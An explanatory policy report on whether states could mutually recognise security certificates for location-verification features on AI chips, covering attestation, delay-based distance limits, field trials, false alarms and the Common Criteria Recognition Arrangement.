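# Mutual recognition of security evaluations for certifying chip governance features

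## What a chip certificate would have to vouch for

Under mutual recognition of security evaluations, states agree to treat each other's product certificates as equivalent to their own, without repeating the tests behind them. Governments have had such arrangements for information technology since the 1990s. Two working examples are the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), under which 36 states recognise certain certificates for products such as operating systems and network equipment, and a US–Canadian programme that validates cryptographic modules against the US federal standard FIPS 140.

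Rules that governments are considering for advanced AI chips raise the same question of whose tests to accept. The rules would require a chip governance feature, a function in or around a chip that lets an outside party check or limit where or how the chip is used. The feature closest to becoming law is location verification, meaning any method of checking that a chip is where its owner or exporter says it is. If several allied states adopt such a rule, each must either test the chips itself or accept somebody else's certificate.

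Suppose a company in California designs a chip, a factory in Taiwan makes it, and a Dutch firm installs it in its data centre in Malaysia. In this example, Dutch law requires a working location check on every such chip the firm buys. The chip comes with an American certificate, but Dutch officials have not seen the design files, the production line or the data centre. They must decide whether to rely on the certificate as evidence that the location check works.

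This route is ordinary. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but the factories are outside the United States. A chip may also pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Each sale is a chance to divert it.

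### Why governments want the feature

The motive is smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have taken them there anyway. Epoch AI, in *Diversion and resale* (2026), estimates that by the end of 2025 they had moved about 466,000 chips of various models, with the computing power of about 660,000 Nvidia H100s. That would be roughly a third of China's total. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling has been detected; Epoch AI allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. It used two methods. Scaling up the cases in indictments and press investigations to account for undetected ones gave a median of about 530,000, and multiplying the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by what each might handle gave about 700,000. An earlier estimate by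 CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, drew partly on 132 listings in Chinese online marketplaces, data that CNAS itself called patchy and probably unreliable. The two organizations' estimates agree fairly well, but Epoch AI borrowed part of its market model from CNAS, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks. Publicly alleged cases alone come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, though most of these cases are still unproven in court.

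The Chip Security Act, a pending US bill, would require some mechanism for detecting diversion on exported AI chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that it was under negotiation in November 2026 as part of the annual defence bill. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip export bills that committee members want in the defence bill, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026), which cites Politico.

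### Keys, firmware and attestation

Before a server can use a chip's report of its location, it must verify that the report came from that chip and not another computer. It does this through attestation, in which a device uses a key held in its hardware to sign a statement about its identity and the firmware it runs. Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls the chip, and the maker can replace it with an update.

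1. During manufacture, each chip receives its own private key, in a part of the hardware that ordinary software cannot read. The maker signs a record stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. When the chip starts, a small program fixed permanently in the hardware computes a digital fingerprint of the firmware and stores it in a protected place. Changing even one line of the firmware changes the fingerprint.
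3. An outside server sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs the random number and the fingerprint together with its private key and returns the result. Because the number is new, a recording of an old reply is useless.
5. The server checks the signature against the public key, checks the maker's record for that key, and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved firmware versions.

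In delay-based location verification, the server also times the reply and calculates the chip's maximum possible distance from how far the signal could have travelled in that time.

Much of the technology for verifying a chip's location already exists. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, says that Nvidia's documentation shows its processors already contain the necessary key, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The remaining work is mostly on firmware and servers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a firmware update that would give the chip a limited channel for answering "landmark" servers, which are trusted machines at known locations. For a certifier, firmware has the advantage of being quick to deploy on chips that customers already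 own, but it is also the part most likely to change after a laboratory has examined it.

A valid attestation signature shows that whoever replied holds the key. It identifies the chip only if the key has never left the hardware and the maker has issued honest records, so somebody has to vouch for both.

### Four claims that look like one

"The location check works" bundles together four claims:

- The cryptography is correct.
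- The feature resists tampering.
- The reported location is true.
- The people who run the surrounding servers, registries and inspections do so honestly.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold, and the evidence for each comes from a different place.

Correct cryptography is the easiest property to establish. A laboratory can feed known inputs to the chip and compare the outputs with published answers, and it can examine how the chip generates random numbers. The results should be the same whichever country's laboratory runs the tests. However, these tests don't establish whether the standard itself is sound, so a chip that correctly implemented a weakened standard would pass. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption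 standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG.

Tamper resistance is harder, because the suspected attacker owns the chip. Most security products protect their owner against outsiders, but a location check protects a government against the owner, who can work on the hardware for as long as he likes and can afford to ruin a few samples. A smuggler who extracted the chip's private key could leave a cheap device in Malaysia to respond to the server's location checks while the chip ran in Shenzhen. Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial designs are good enough for high-stakes international use, because their makers had milder threats in mind and are in a hurry to ship, and buyers are poorly placed to judge the result. They add that engineers can often verify a chip's logic and firmware after the fact, but that physical defences are much harder to verify this way. A laboratory's finding on tampering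 is therefore an expert judgement about how much effort an attack would take.

Neither of those guarantees a true location, because the reply travels over a network that the chip's designer does not control. Avellar and Grunewald note that an operator can lengthen the reply time by sending traffic on a detour, or shorten it with private high-speed fibre, to hide the chip's position or suggest a different one. No laboratory can verify the location by examining the chip alone, since the result depends on where the landmark servers are and what lies between them and the data centre. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* therefore judges location methods on verifiability, accuracy and repeatability as well as security.

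Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a chip in a Singapore server might be running regional cloud services for an American company, or it might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Location data therefore can't be expected to reveal who is using a chip, but this is less of an objection to certifying the location check, as long as the certificate makes no claim about users.

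The claim furthest from the chip is that the surrounding system operates honestly. Avellar and Grunewald point out that an adversary who takes over a landmark server can falsify the timings without touching any processor. The check also needs a record of where each chip ought to be, which is why IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommended pairing it with a central chip registry. If the registry entry is wrong, even a correct measurement will mislead. The system also depends on the inspectors who follow up an alarm. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro helped smuggle servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. A certificate for the chips would not by itself have exposed the replicas. An inspector would have had a better chance of detecting them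 by requesting an attestation from a powered-on machine, which Avellar and Grunewald suggest as a stronger check than reading stickers.

Proposals differ on who should run the landmark servers. Avellar and Grunewald assign the network to chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD. CSET would give it to a third party certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, because a company that checks its own customers has a conflict of interest. CSET's argument is stronger, at least for foreign governments, because an ally has even less reason than Washington to rely on a vendor's word about its own sales. For now, practice is moving toward monitoring by vendors. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in AI computing to use its own monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence (Martin 2026, *Nvidia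 To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). BIS has no system for accrediting independent auditors.

A product certificate normally covers only the cryptography and the resistance to tampering, because of how evaluations are scoped. Under the Common Criteria, the international standard behind the CCRA, every evaluation starts from a security target, a document that states which part of the product the laboratory will examine, against which threats and under which assumptions. Landmark servers and registries would most naturally be listed as assumptions. The Dutch officials would then hold a certificate that the chip signs correctly and guards its key against an attacker of a given skill, provided that the servers are where their operator says and the operator is honest. They would need other evidence for those two conditions. Governments could certify the operator too, which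 is in effect what CSET proposes, but that certificate would concern an organisation and its conduct, which can change quickly.

### From vendor to recognising state

Four parties are involved when a foreign government accepts a chip design as secure. The vendor writes the security target, supplies design documents and samples, and in most schemes chooses and pays the laboratory. The laboratory evaluates the product against the stated requirements, trusting the vendor that the documents are complete and that the samples match what the factory will ship. A certification body, usually a government agency or an organisation acting for one, then reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate. This step, called certification or validation, confirms that the laboratory did the work properly and that the work supports its conclusions. The certifier rarely repeats the tests, so it relies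 on the laboratory's competence and candour. The recognising state generally sees the certificate and a public summary, and may never have dealt with the laboratory, so it relies on the certification body and the government behind it.

Mutual recognition can work well between allies. Rivals would want more assurance, and Aarne and Petrie describe three possible ways to provide it: a detailed international review in which the designers justify every choice, a new design drawn up jointly, or two security processors in each device, one from each bloc, with the device locking if their outputs differ. Mutual recognition takes less work than these options because it relies on political trust that already exists.

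Even between allies, a certificate doesn't establish that the factory's chips match the certified design. It covers the design and the samples that the laboratory saw, while the Dutch firm buys chips off a production line in Taiwan. For their more demanding setting, Aarne and Petrie suggest picking perhaps one in a thousand finished devices at random and testing each exhaustively, including by detailed physical imaging. If a saboteur slips *n* altered chips into production and testers sample a share *p* of the output, the chance of picking at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At that sampling rate, the chance is 63% for a thousand altered chips and below 10% for a hundred. The testers must still recognise that the chip has been altered.

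Recognition can also mean either accepting another state's *test results* or accepting its *requirements* as equivalent to one's own. Suppose the American rule requires a chip to protect its key against an attacker with a well-equipped laboratory, while the Dutch rule requires protection against software attacks only. If the United States accepts Dutch test results, its officials can see that nobody has tried the laboratory attack and can ask for that one test before approving the chip. If the United States has accepted the Dutch requirements as equivalent, the chip would be approved without that test. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers equivalent regulations and other members' conformity assessments in separate articles.

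Under the Common Criteria model, members mainly recognize each other's evaluation results. They share a language for writing requirements and a method for testing against them, but each still decides what its own buyers must demand. Treating different countries' requirements as equivalent would be premature for location checks in any case. CSET advises American regulators to let each company choose its own method at first and to consider prescribing one only after a testing period. Until then, an ally would have few settled requirements to call equivalent.

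### Where recognition could fail

The most mundane difficulty is how long certification takes. An evaluation applies to a particular version of a product. If the maker releases new firmware or a new chip before the evaluation is finished, the certificate will cover a version that customers no longer run. Legislators may not wait for certification either. The version of the Chip Security Act that Rehman quotes would put the mandate into force within a year of enactment.

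Laboratory capture is the tendency of an evaluator to favour the company that chooses and pays it. This is a risk at the stage of certification with the least room for error, because everyone at later stages relies on the laboratory's report. A recognising state has no contract with the laboratory and is unlikely to notice if its standards slip. A vendor with several laboratories to choose from can hire the most lenient one.

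National-security exceptions let a state decline another state's certificate on security grounds. For firewalls and operating systems, a government might reasonably reserve such a clause for rare cases. But national security is the whole reason for requiring the location check on AI chips, so a state would hardly need to stretch the exception to refuse a chip's certificate.

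## Measurements and simulations of chip location checks

A location check times a chip's reply and infers the chip's location from that time alone, so it cannot directly detect which country the chip is in. Officials deciding whether to accept a foreign certificate therefore need the location claim in kilometres, along with the conditions under which it holds.

### From milliseconds to kilometres

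Suppose a trusted server sends a chip a fresh random number and receives the signed reply *T* milliseconds later. The chip spent *p* of those milliseconds producing the signature. The signal spent the rest travelling out and back, so it covered the distance *d* twice in *T* − *p* milliseconds. If no signal travels faster than *v* kilometres per millisecond, then

*d* ≤ *v* × (*T* − *p*) / 2

If a round trip takes 8 ms and processing accounts for 2 ms of it, the signal travels for 6 ms, or 3 ms each way. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip is at most 600 km from the server. At the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, the limit is 900 km.

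The right figure depends on the attacker. Most internet traffic runs through fibre, so 600 km is reasonable for an honest data centre operator. But microwave links carry signals at nearly the speed of light, and stock traders have built them to gain a few milliseconds. A certifier who thinks a smuggler might build one has to use 900 km.

Similarly, the formula is safe only if the processing time, *p*, is the shortest time in which anyone could produce the signature. If the certifier assumes 2 ms and a smuggler manages it in 1 ms, an 8 ms reply leaves 7 ms for travel. The chip could then be 700 km away in fibre, while the server would calculate a distance of at most 600 km. A laboratory can time signatures on sample chips, but it would have to look for the fastest achievable time rather than the average. The cautious alternative is to subtract nothing, which raises the limits to 800 km in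 fibre and 1,200 km at light speed.

An operator can delay a chip's reply, but delay cannot make the chip look nearer than it is. If the reply arrives after 20 ms instead of 8, the fibre limit grows from 600 km to 1,800 km, which makes the chip's location much less certain. Alpay and Alpay (2026) conclude in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* that a fast reply places a chip near the server, but a slow one is no evidence that the chip is outside a forbidden region. A workable rule would therefore require each chip to prove that it is close to an approved server, because timing alone could not test a rule that merely forbade chips from being in China.

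Avellar and Grunewald's warning that private fibre can shorten the reply time is consistent with this, because it applies to a calculation that allows for typical internet delays. Ordinary traffic takes indirect routes and waits in queues, so a server could convert 6 ms of travel into, say, 300 km instead of 600. This gives a tighter estimate for honest operators' chips, but a smuggler with a direct private line could make a chip appear closer than it was. A server that assumes signals travel at the physical limit draws a wider circle, but private fibre cannot make a chip appear closer than it is. A certificate ought to state which calculation the server uses, because "accurate to 300 km" would be a much weaker guarantee if the server assumed typical delays.

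### Where the servers stand

A small circle requires a nearby server, because the reply takes at least as long as the signal's trip. How small the circle must be depends on the server's distance from China. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province to Kuala Lumpur, is roughly 1,900 km away, so a server in Kuala Lumpur could comfortably rule out China with a limit of 600 km or even 900 km. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so the same circle around a server there would include much of southern China. This is a problem for a certificate meant to be shared by many states, because a check that satisfies Malaysia may be useless to Vietnam even though the chip is identical.

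CSET puts the accuracy of delay-based checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which took the figure from another outlet. At that accuracy, the check cannot reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart. Even that accuracy is hard to achieve, because a signal in fibre travels 32 km and back in about a third of a millisecond, and that time has to include both the journey and all the slack from routing, queues and uncertain processing time. The 2 ms of processing in the example corresponds to 200 km, so an error of even a quarter in the laboratory's figure would use up the whole allowance.

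The obvious remedy is to put the server very close to the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for tamper-resistant security hardware in AI devices, notes that this can make the measurement very precise. It also describes how to limit what the measurement reveals. The device could contact the server without identifying itself, work out its own position, and disclose only that it is in an allowed area. A government that wants proof of compliance but does not want a foreign company to map its data centres might prefer this. The laboratory would also have more to examine, because the device would calculate its own location.

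### A field trial on rented chips

Alpay and Alpay rented GPUs and, with only an ordinary customer's access, tried to check whether the machines were where their providers said. Their timing measurements came mainly from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices with published coordinates.

A B200, one of Nvidia's recent data-centre chips, gave the best result. Of the 169 probes that responded, the researchers discarded one because its reply was physically impossible for its registered position. The other 168 together placed the machine within 44 km of the data centre named by the provider. The tightest limit from a single probe, which had a round trip of 0.79 ms, was a circle with a radius of 79 km. For a V100, a much older chip, 167 probes placed the machine within 270 km of the declared site. The smallest single-probe circle had a radius of 298 km because the nearest usable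 probe was farther away. For both chips, the measurements ruled out all 11 false locations the researchers tried.

Results were much worse where servers were sparse. For a machine supposedly in Sofia, 30 of 48 reference points produced a measurement, and the tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. This was enough to exclude New York and Mumbai, but the test wrongly accepted Reykjavik, some 3,700 km from Sofia. The researchers had to use other evidence, such as which company's network the machine was on, to determine where it was.

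These figures are encouraging for machines whose operators are honest, and they match what the formula predicts about server density, but they are weak support for a certificate. The location results cover only a handful of rented machines, and nobody was trying to cheat. The researchers compared their estimates with the providers' own claims, so "within 44 km" measures agreement with a claim rather than error against a surveyed position. The calculation also assumed that signals travel at fibre speed. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the 79 km circle would grow to nearly 120 km.

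The discarded probe also matters for enforcement. If the researchers had required the machine to lie inside every circle, one wrong coordinate out of 169 would have failed an honest data centre. They instead looked for the location consistent with the most probes. A government network would need a similar rule, and that rule would affect how many servers an attacker had to compromise.

The B200 trial timed an open network port on the host computer, not a signed reply from the chip. To link the location to a particular GPU, Alpay and Alpay measured tiny differences in how quickly each part of the processor reaches memory, and used the pattern as a fingerprint. The pattern barely changed during six hours at full load on one GPU, and it separated two GPUs of different models without error. For distinguishing two GPUs of the same model, which a smuggling investigation would require, they rely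 on earlier research. A fingerprint recorded separately from the network timing also does not prove that the same machine produced both.

Hardware fingerprints are attractive for location checks because a smuggler might extract a chip's private key. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protecting that key the main security issue for remote location checks. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, therefore propose replacing the key with a fingerprint, and report up to 100% correct re-identification in small-scale tests. That is their best result, and it may not hold for larger numbers of chips. A method that confuses one pair of chips in ten thousand could look perfect in a small test and still produce many false matches across a national fleet.

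Nvidia monitors far more chips than any researcher does. Its tool, Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and *EconoTimes' Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* describes it as using server telemetry and communication delays. Voltgrid News points out that the 100,000 figure is Nvidia's own and that no outsider has checked it. The announcement did not list the chip models covered or give the total number of chips Nvidia has sold. The figure also doesn't measure how often the tool gets a chip's location wrong. A published error rate for chips whose locations auditors had confirmed in person would be more useful to a certifier than all the trials so far.

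### How timing compares with inspection

Governments can also inspect chips in person. CSET's 2026 study compared delay-based checks with other methods across five families: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes delay-based checks, satellite positioning and inference from the networks a chip connects to. Only physical inspections and delay-based checks met all four of CSET's criteria (verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability). The other methods all fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. Satellite positioning, for example, is much more precise than delay-based checks but easier to falsify, as IAPS had already argued.

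In an August 2026 IAPS report, Avellar and Grunewald rated a similar set of methods for maturity, effectiveness and the access each requires. The table shows their ratings alongside CSET's verdicts.

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access required | Meets CSET's four criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export documentation checks | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive | No direct counterpart |
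| On-site inspections | Established | High | Invasive | Yes |
| Remote video inspections | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | No |
| Auditor-directed video walkthroughs | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive | No |
| Random return requests | Novel | High | Relatively invasive | No (as mail-in inspections) |
| Delay-based location verification | Novel | High | Not invasive | Yes |

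The two studies disagree about asking owners to send in chips for inspection. In Avellar and Grunewald's scheme, the US government would pick serial numbers at random and give each owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to a nearby embassy or consulate. They rate this highly but acknowledge that an owner might send a replica or a different chip with the right serial number. CSET's stricter assessment seems the better guide for certification, because an owner could fly a chip from southern China to Malaysia well within two days, and the embassy would need staff who could recognise a forgery.

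A chip's location check can be rated "high" for effectiveness and still not be secure enough to withstand a well-funded state. Avellar and Grunewald count a mechanism as useful if it makes evasion more expensive, even if a determined smuggler could still get around it. Scher and Thiergart assume that well-funded states will try to defeat the check, and they expect it to need better chip security than exists today.

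CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it could be expected to detect. Tavenner reports that physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks in any scenario. This is plausible because inspectors have to travel to each site, while a server can query thousands of chips. However, running more scenarios does not test an assumption that all of them share. The simulation supports ranking the two methods by cost-effectiveness, but it cannot replace a detection rate measured on real smuggled chips.

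The cost of location checks looks modest. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. Spread over the 100,000 chips that Nvidia says it monitors, the servers would cost $25 to $125 per chip each year. This excludes the cost of investigators to follow up alarms. CSET describes the overall cost as "feasible but non-trivial" and wants physical inspections reserved for that follow-up.

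CSET also says that the shortcomings of location verification limit its net value and have received too little attention. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the study, told Tavenner that the extra costs might deter some smuggling but that exactly how much is unknowable. Chips also cannot respond to a server while they are in a crate or a warehouse, so, as Avellar and Grunewald note, the check would miss a diversion in transit. At best, the chip's failure to appear at its destination would raise suspicion later.

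### When honest chips fail

A check can also raise a false alarm. An undated advisory from Nvidia describes a case involving attestation on its Hopper chips, which include the H100. Nvidia had introduced a repair for faulty high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged next to the processor. During diagnostics, the repair permanently switched off the bad memory channels by setting fuses in the hardware, and the chip could then keep working normally.

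The repair also changed the physical measurements that attestation compares with approved values. Older versions of the driver, the software through which the computer operates the GPU, did not recognise the new values as legitimate and reported a mismatch, as they might have for a chip that somebody had tampered with. Nvidia listed five affected driver versions and told customers to upgrade to a later one. It stressed that these failures were not a security vulnerability, and advised customers who saw a failure before upgrading to refer their security teams to the advisory.

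This is a nuisance for a data-centre operator, but it is harder for an export-control agency to deal with, because a smuggler could also claim that a chip had been repaired. The advisory gives no failure rate, so it does not establish how common the problem was. But it shows that an outdated list of acceptable values can cause a false alarm even when the cryptography works correctly. A laboratory that tested only new chips would not have found the fault.

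Ordinary maintenance will cause alarms too. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. They use the figure to argue that return requests would add little to the existing work of swapping chips. At that rate, about 450 chips a year in a fleet of 100,000 would leave their racks for innocent reasons, and each would stop answering the server, as a stolen chip might.

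Even a low false-alarm rate can overwhelm investigators if smuggling is rare. Suppose 1,000 chips in a fleet of 100,000 have been diverted, and the check catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the rest. It would produce 900 genuine alarms and 990 false ones. If only 100 chips had been diverted, it would produce 90 genuine alarms and 999 false ones, so inspectors would follow up about eleven false alarms for every genuine one.

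### Numbers for a certificate

"Works as claimed" could thus become a set of figures that a laboratory can test. The certificate would report the error radius with the signal speed, minimum processing time and greatest permitted distance to a server, since the radius means little without them. The false-alarm rate would be measured on a sample that included repaired chips, old drivers and congested networks. The certificate would also describe the assumed attacker's money and time, how many chips they could destroy while practising, and whether they could open the package to look for the key. It would limit how long a chip may go without responding before the check counts as failed, because an owner could otherwise avoid failing by disconnecting the chip from the network.

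A laboratory can establish most of this on a test bench, but somebody would have to measure the real error radius at each data centre, and again when the network changed. A laboratory also cannot determine what share of an agency's alarms will be genuine, because that depends on how many chips smugglers are diverting, and Epoch AI's estimates of that number are very uncertain.

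## What the recognition agreements commit states to

In the early 1990s, a company that sold secure products to several governments had to satisfy several standards. The United States used the Orange Book, Canada used a standard derived from it, and France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom shared a European standard called ITSEC. According to the Common Criteria website, these governments merged their standards so that products sold internationally would not need a new evaluation in each country. The merged standard became ISO/IEC 15408 in 1999, and governments signed the CCRA in May 2000.

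Laboratories evaluate products against the Common Criteria, and under the CCRA governments promise to accept the results. Laboratories can evaluate at any of seven levels, but for most products the members promise to recognise only the first two. A location check needs a higher level of evaluation if smugglers are going to attack it with laboratory equipment.

### From security target to certificate

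Suppose the Californian company wants a certificate for its chip's location check. It first writes the security target, which defines how much of the chip the laboratory will examine. This could be the whole processor, or only the small security block that holds the key and signs replies, along with that block's firmware. A narrow scope is cheaper and lets the evaluators go deeper, but they have to rely on assumptions about everything outside it. If the company leaves out the speed of the signing circuit, for instance, the laboratory has no reason to look for the fastest achievable signature, even though the distance limit depends on it.

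The security target also lists the threats, such as an owner trying to extract the key, and the functions that counter them. The company can define all of this itself or claim conformance to a protection profile, which other people have written for that category of product. If the company defines everything itself, it largely decides what its chip is tested against, so two chips could both be certified for "location verification" after very different tests.

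The Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) sets how much evidence the company must provide and how closely the laboratory must examine the product. At EAL2, the evaluators work mainly from descriptions of the product's interfaces and basic design. At EAL4, they also examine a sample of the implementation, such as source code or the hardware description used to manufacture the chip. The Indian Common Criteria Certification Scheme points out that a higher level means more extensive verification, not necessarily better security. Companies can also augment a level with individual requirements from a higher one, and the label "EAL4+" doesn't specify which requirements were added.

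For a location check, the most important requirement is vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN in the standard's notation), which has its own scale from 1 to 5. Evaluators search for weaknesses, try to exploit them, and work out how capable an attacker would have to be to succeed. They score each attack on the time, expertise, inside knowledge and equipment it requires, and on how hard it is to get access to the product. An attack that takes an expert months and requires custom equipment scores high. The product passes at a given level if every attack that works requires a more capable attacker than that level assumes. Levels 1 and 2 assume an attacker of basic ability, level 3 "enhanced-basic", level 4 moderate and level 5 high.

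Under this scoring, a firewall in a locked server room gains some points because attackers cannot easily reach it. A chip in a smuggler's hands gains no points for access, so its rating depends only on the time, skill, knowledge and equipment an attack requires.

The laboratory writes up its findings in an evaluation technical report. After reviewing it, the certification body issues a certificate and publishes a certification report. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), which governs the EU's Common Criteria scheme, requires this public report to include the version of every component, the exact configuration that the laboratory tested, and the assumptions about the product's surroundings. Dutch officials holding a certificate for the chip would benefit from reading the assumptions first.

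The regulation also partly addresses the gap between the samples that a laboratory evaluates and the chips that a factory ships. An applicant must undertake that the products it sells under the certificate are "strictly identical" to the evaluated one, and must keep a specimen. An investigator could therefore compare a chip from Malaysia with the specimen, but only after something had raised suspicion. National authorities select at least 4% of certificates for checking each year, but because they sample certificates rather than chips, the check is unlikely to reveal a small altered batch from the factory.

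### The two routes in Article 2

Governments ratified the present version of the CCRA on 8 September 2014, according to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*. BSI is Germany's federal cybersecurity agency and its certification body. Article 2 sets out what members recognise, and a product can qualify in two ways:

- It can conform to a collaborative protection profile, written by an international group that the CCRA's management committee has endorsed. Members then recognise the assurance requirements in that profile, which can go as high as those of EAL4.
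- It can have a certificate based on its own security target or on an ordinary protection profile. Members then recognise the result only up to EAL2.

Both routes also cover flaw remediation, meaning the vendor's procedures for dealing with reported faults.

Recognition up to EAL4 comes with restrictive conditions. In the vision statement that led to the 2014 text, the CCRA (2012) management committee would let a profile go beyond EAL2 only if its writers could show that different national schemes would reproduce each other's results. A certificate claiming the profile could not add assurance requirements. On those terms, a chip maker could not add a tougher tampering test to a modest collaborative profile and expect every member to recognise the addition.

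The promise is also cautious. Under the earlier text, CCRA's *Arrangement on the Recognition of Common Criteria Certificates* (2000), members "plan to recognise" each other's certificates in accordance with their own laws. The management committee explained in 2012 that recognition means only accepting the work another scheme did under the Common Criteria. A certificate may not be enough for a particular use, and other requirements or laws may apply.

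So Dutch officials could accept everything in an American certificate and still bar the chip under their own requirements. Article 3 also lets a member decline a certificate if recognizing it would conflict with the member's law, or for uses that involve classified information.

### Why members narrowed the promise

Under the 2000 arrangement, which went further than the current one, members recognised any product's certificate up to EAL4, whether or not the product followed a protection profile. BSI notes that the old limit applied until September 2017 for evaluations already under way when the new text was introduced.

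The change began at a meeting in Paris in September 2012, where the CCRA management committee agreed on the vision statement (CCRA 2012). Its members wanted evaluation results to be repeatable and comparable. Security targets written by individual vendors make this difficult, because two firewalls can both reach EAL4 after tests of different functions against different threats. A government cannot easily tell from the certificates which firewall is better, or whether its own laboratory would have reached the same verdict.

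The committee proposed collaborative profiles, in which government agencies, vendors and laboratories would agree on one set of requirements for each type of product, with supporting documents to explain how to test them. The committee hoped to raise the general security of off-the-shelf products without much effect on their price or how soon buyers could get them. Every nation supported the idea, but two objected to limiting recognition of everything else to EAL2.

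A critic on the blog of atsec (2013), an evaluation laboratory, thought the plan was bound to fail. The critic mainly complained that the CCRA had never properly specified the technical competence that schemes and laboratories need, or how to oversee them so that their results would be comparable. The critic also found that, nearly a year after the Paris meeting, none of the 119 protection profiles on the Common Criteria website was collaborative.

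The second complaint is now out of date, since announcements in Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025) record collaborative profiles for network devices, disk encryption, databases and printers, among others. The complaint about competence is harder to dismiss, even though a laboratory that sells evaluations has an interest in a high ceiling. Two laboratories can follow the same profile and still differ in how well they carry out its tests, especially for physical attacks on chips, where the outcome depends heavily on the evaluators' skill and equipment.

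The committee left evaluation at levels beyond the collaborative profiles to national requirements, including those of national security, and to narrower agreements, either between two states or within a group such as Europe's SOG-IS. Testing whether an AI chip can resist a smuggler closely matches the kind of evaluation left to these arrangements.

### A Dutch EAL4 certificate in the United States

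Suppose the company instead takes its chip to a Dutch laboratory and obtains a certificate at EAL4, without a collaborative profile. According to BSI, other members recognise components above the limit only at the limit. The chip therefore counts as EAL2 in the United States, as it would if the Dutch laboratory had evaluated it at EAL6.

The Dutch evaluators examined part of the implementation and tested the chip against an attacker of enhanced-basic ability. American officials have committed to treating the chip as though the evaluators had seen only its basic design and considered an attacker of basic ability. If American law required the EAL4 analysis, the company would have the right evidence but no assurance that American officials would accept it. It might have to pay for the same work twice, which the arrangement was meant to prevent.

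American officials can still read the certification report and decide to rely on the extra work too. But that would be their choice, and they could decide differently for the next chip, so a vendor planning a product two years ahead cannot count on it. The limit also applies in the other direction, so an American EAL4 certificate without a collaborative profile would count as EAL2 in the Netherlands.

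A collaborative profile for AI chips would raise the limit, though perhaps not far enough. EAL4 includes vulnerability analysis at level 3, but assessing resistance to a smuggler with expert help and specialised equipment requires level 4 or 5. States could then use the CCRA to share evidence that the chip resists fairly simple attacks, but each would still have to decide for itself whether the key was safe from a well-funded laboratory.

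The *News and Events* announcements run to December 2025 and mention no collaborative profile for AI chips. The closest profile is for "dedicated security components", which protect keys and other secrets inside a larger device. The group behind it released a first draft document in December 2016 and published version 1.0 in September 2020, nearly four years later. A draft of version 2.0 went out for public review in 2024. The security block on an AI chip might fit this profile, but a new profile for location verification could easily take longer to write than the one year the Chip Security Act would allow for the whole mandate.

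### Who may issue certificates, and who checks them

The 2000 arrangement accepted governmental and non-governmental certification bodies. The 2014 version accepts only government bodies, although the laboratories under them are usually commercial. This restriction has some value for chip governance because a foreign government can take a complaint about a certificate directly to another government.

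New members need the unanimous consent of existing members. A state that wants to issue certificates must also undergo a shadow certification, in which experts from existing members follow a real case to judge whether the state's certifiers are competent. This is better evidence than a review of written procedures because the experts see how the certifiers handle a laboratory's actual findings. However, the evidence is limited to the product being evaluated. For example, certifiers who supervise a good evaluation of a network switch have not shown that they can supervise an attempt to extract a key from a processor.

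After admission, other members assess each certification body at least once every five years. These assessments are voluntary, so the state under assessment must consent. In five years, a laboratory could evaluate several generations of AI chips without anyone from abroad checking how its certification body supervises it.

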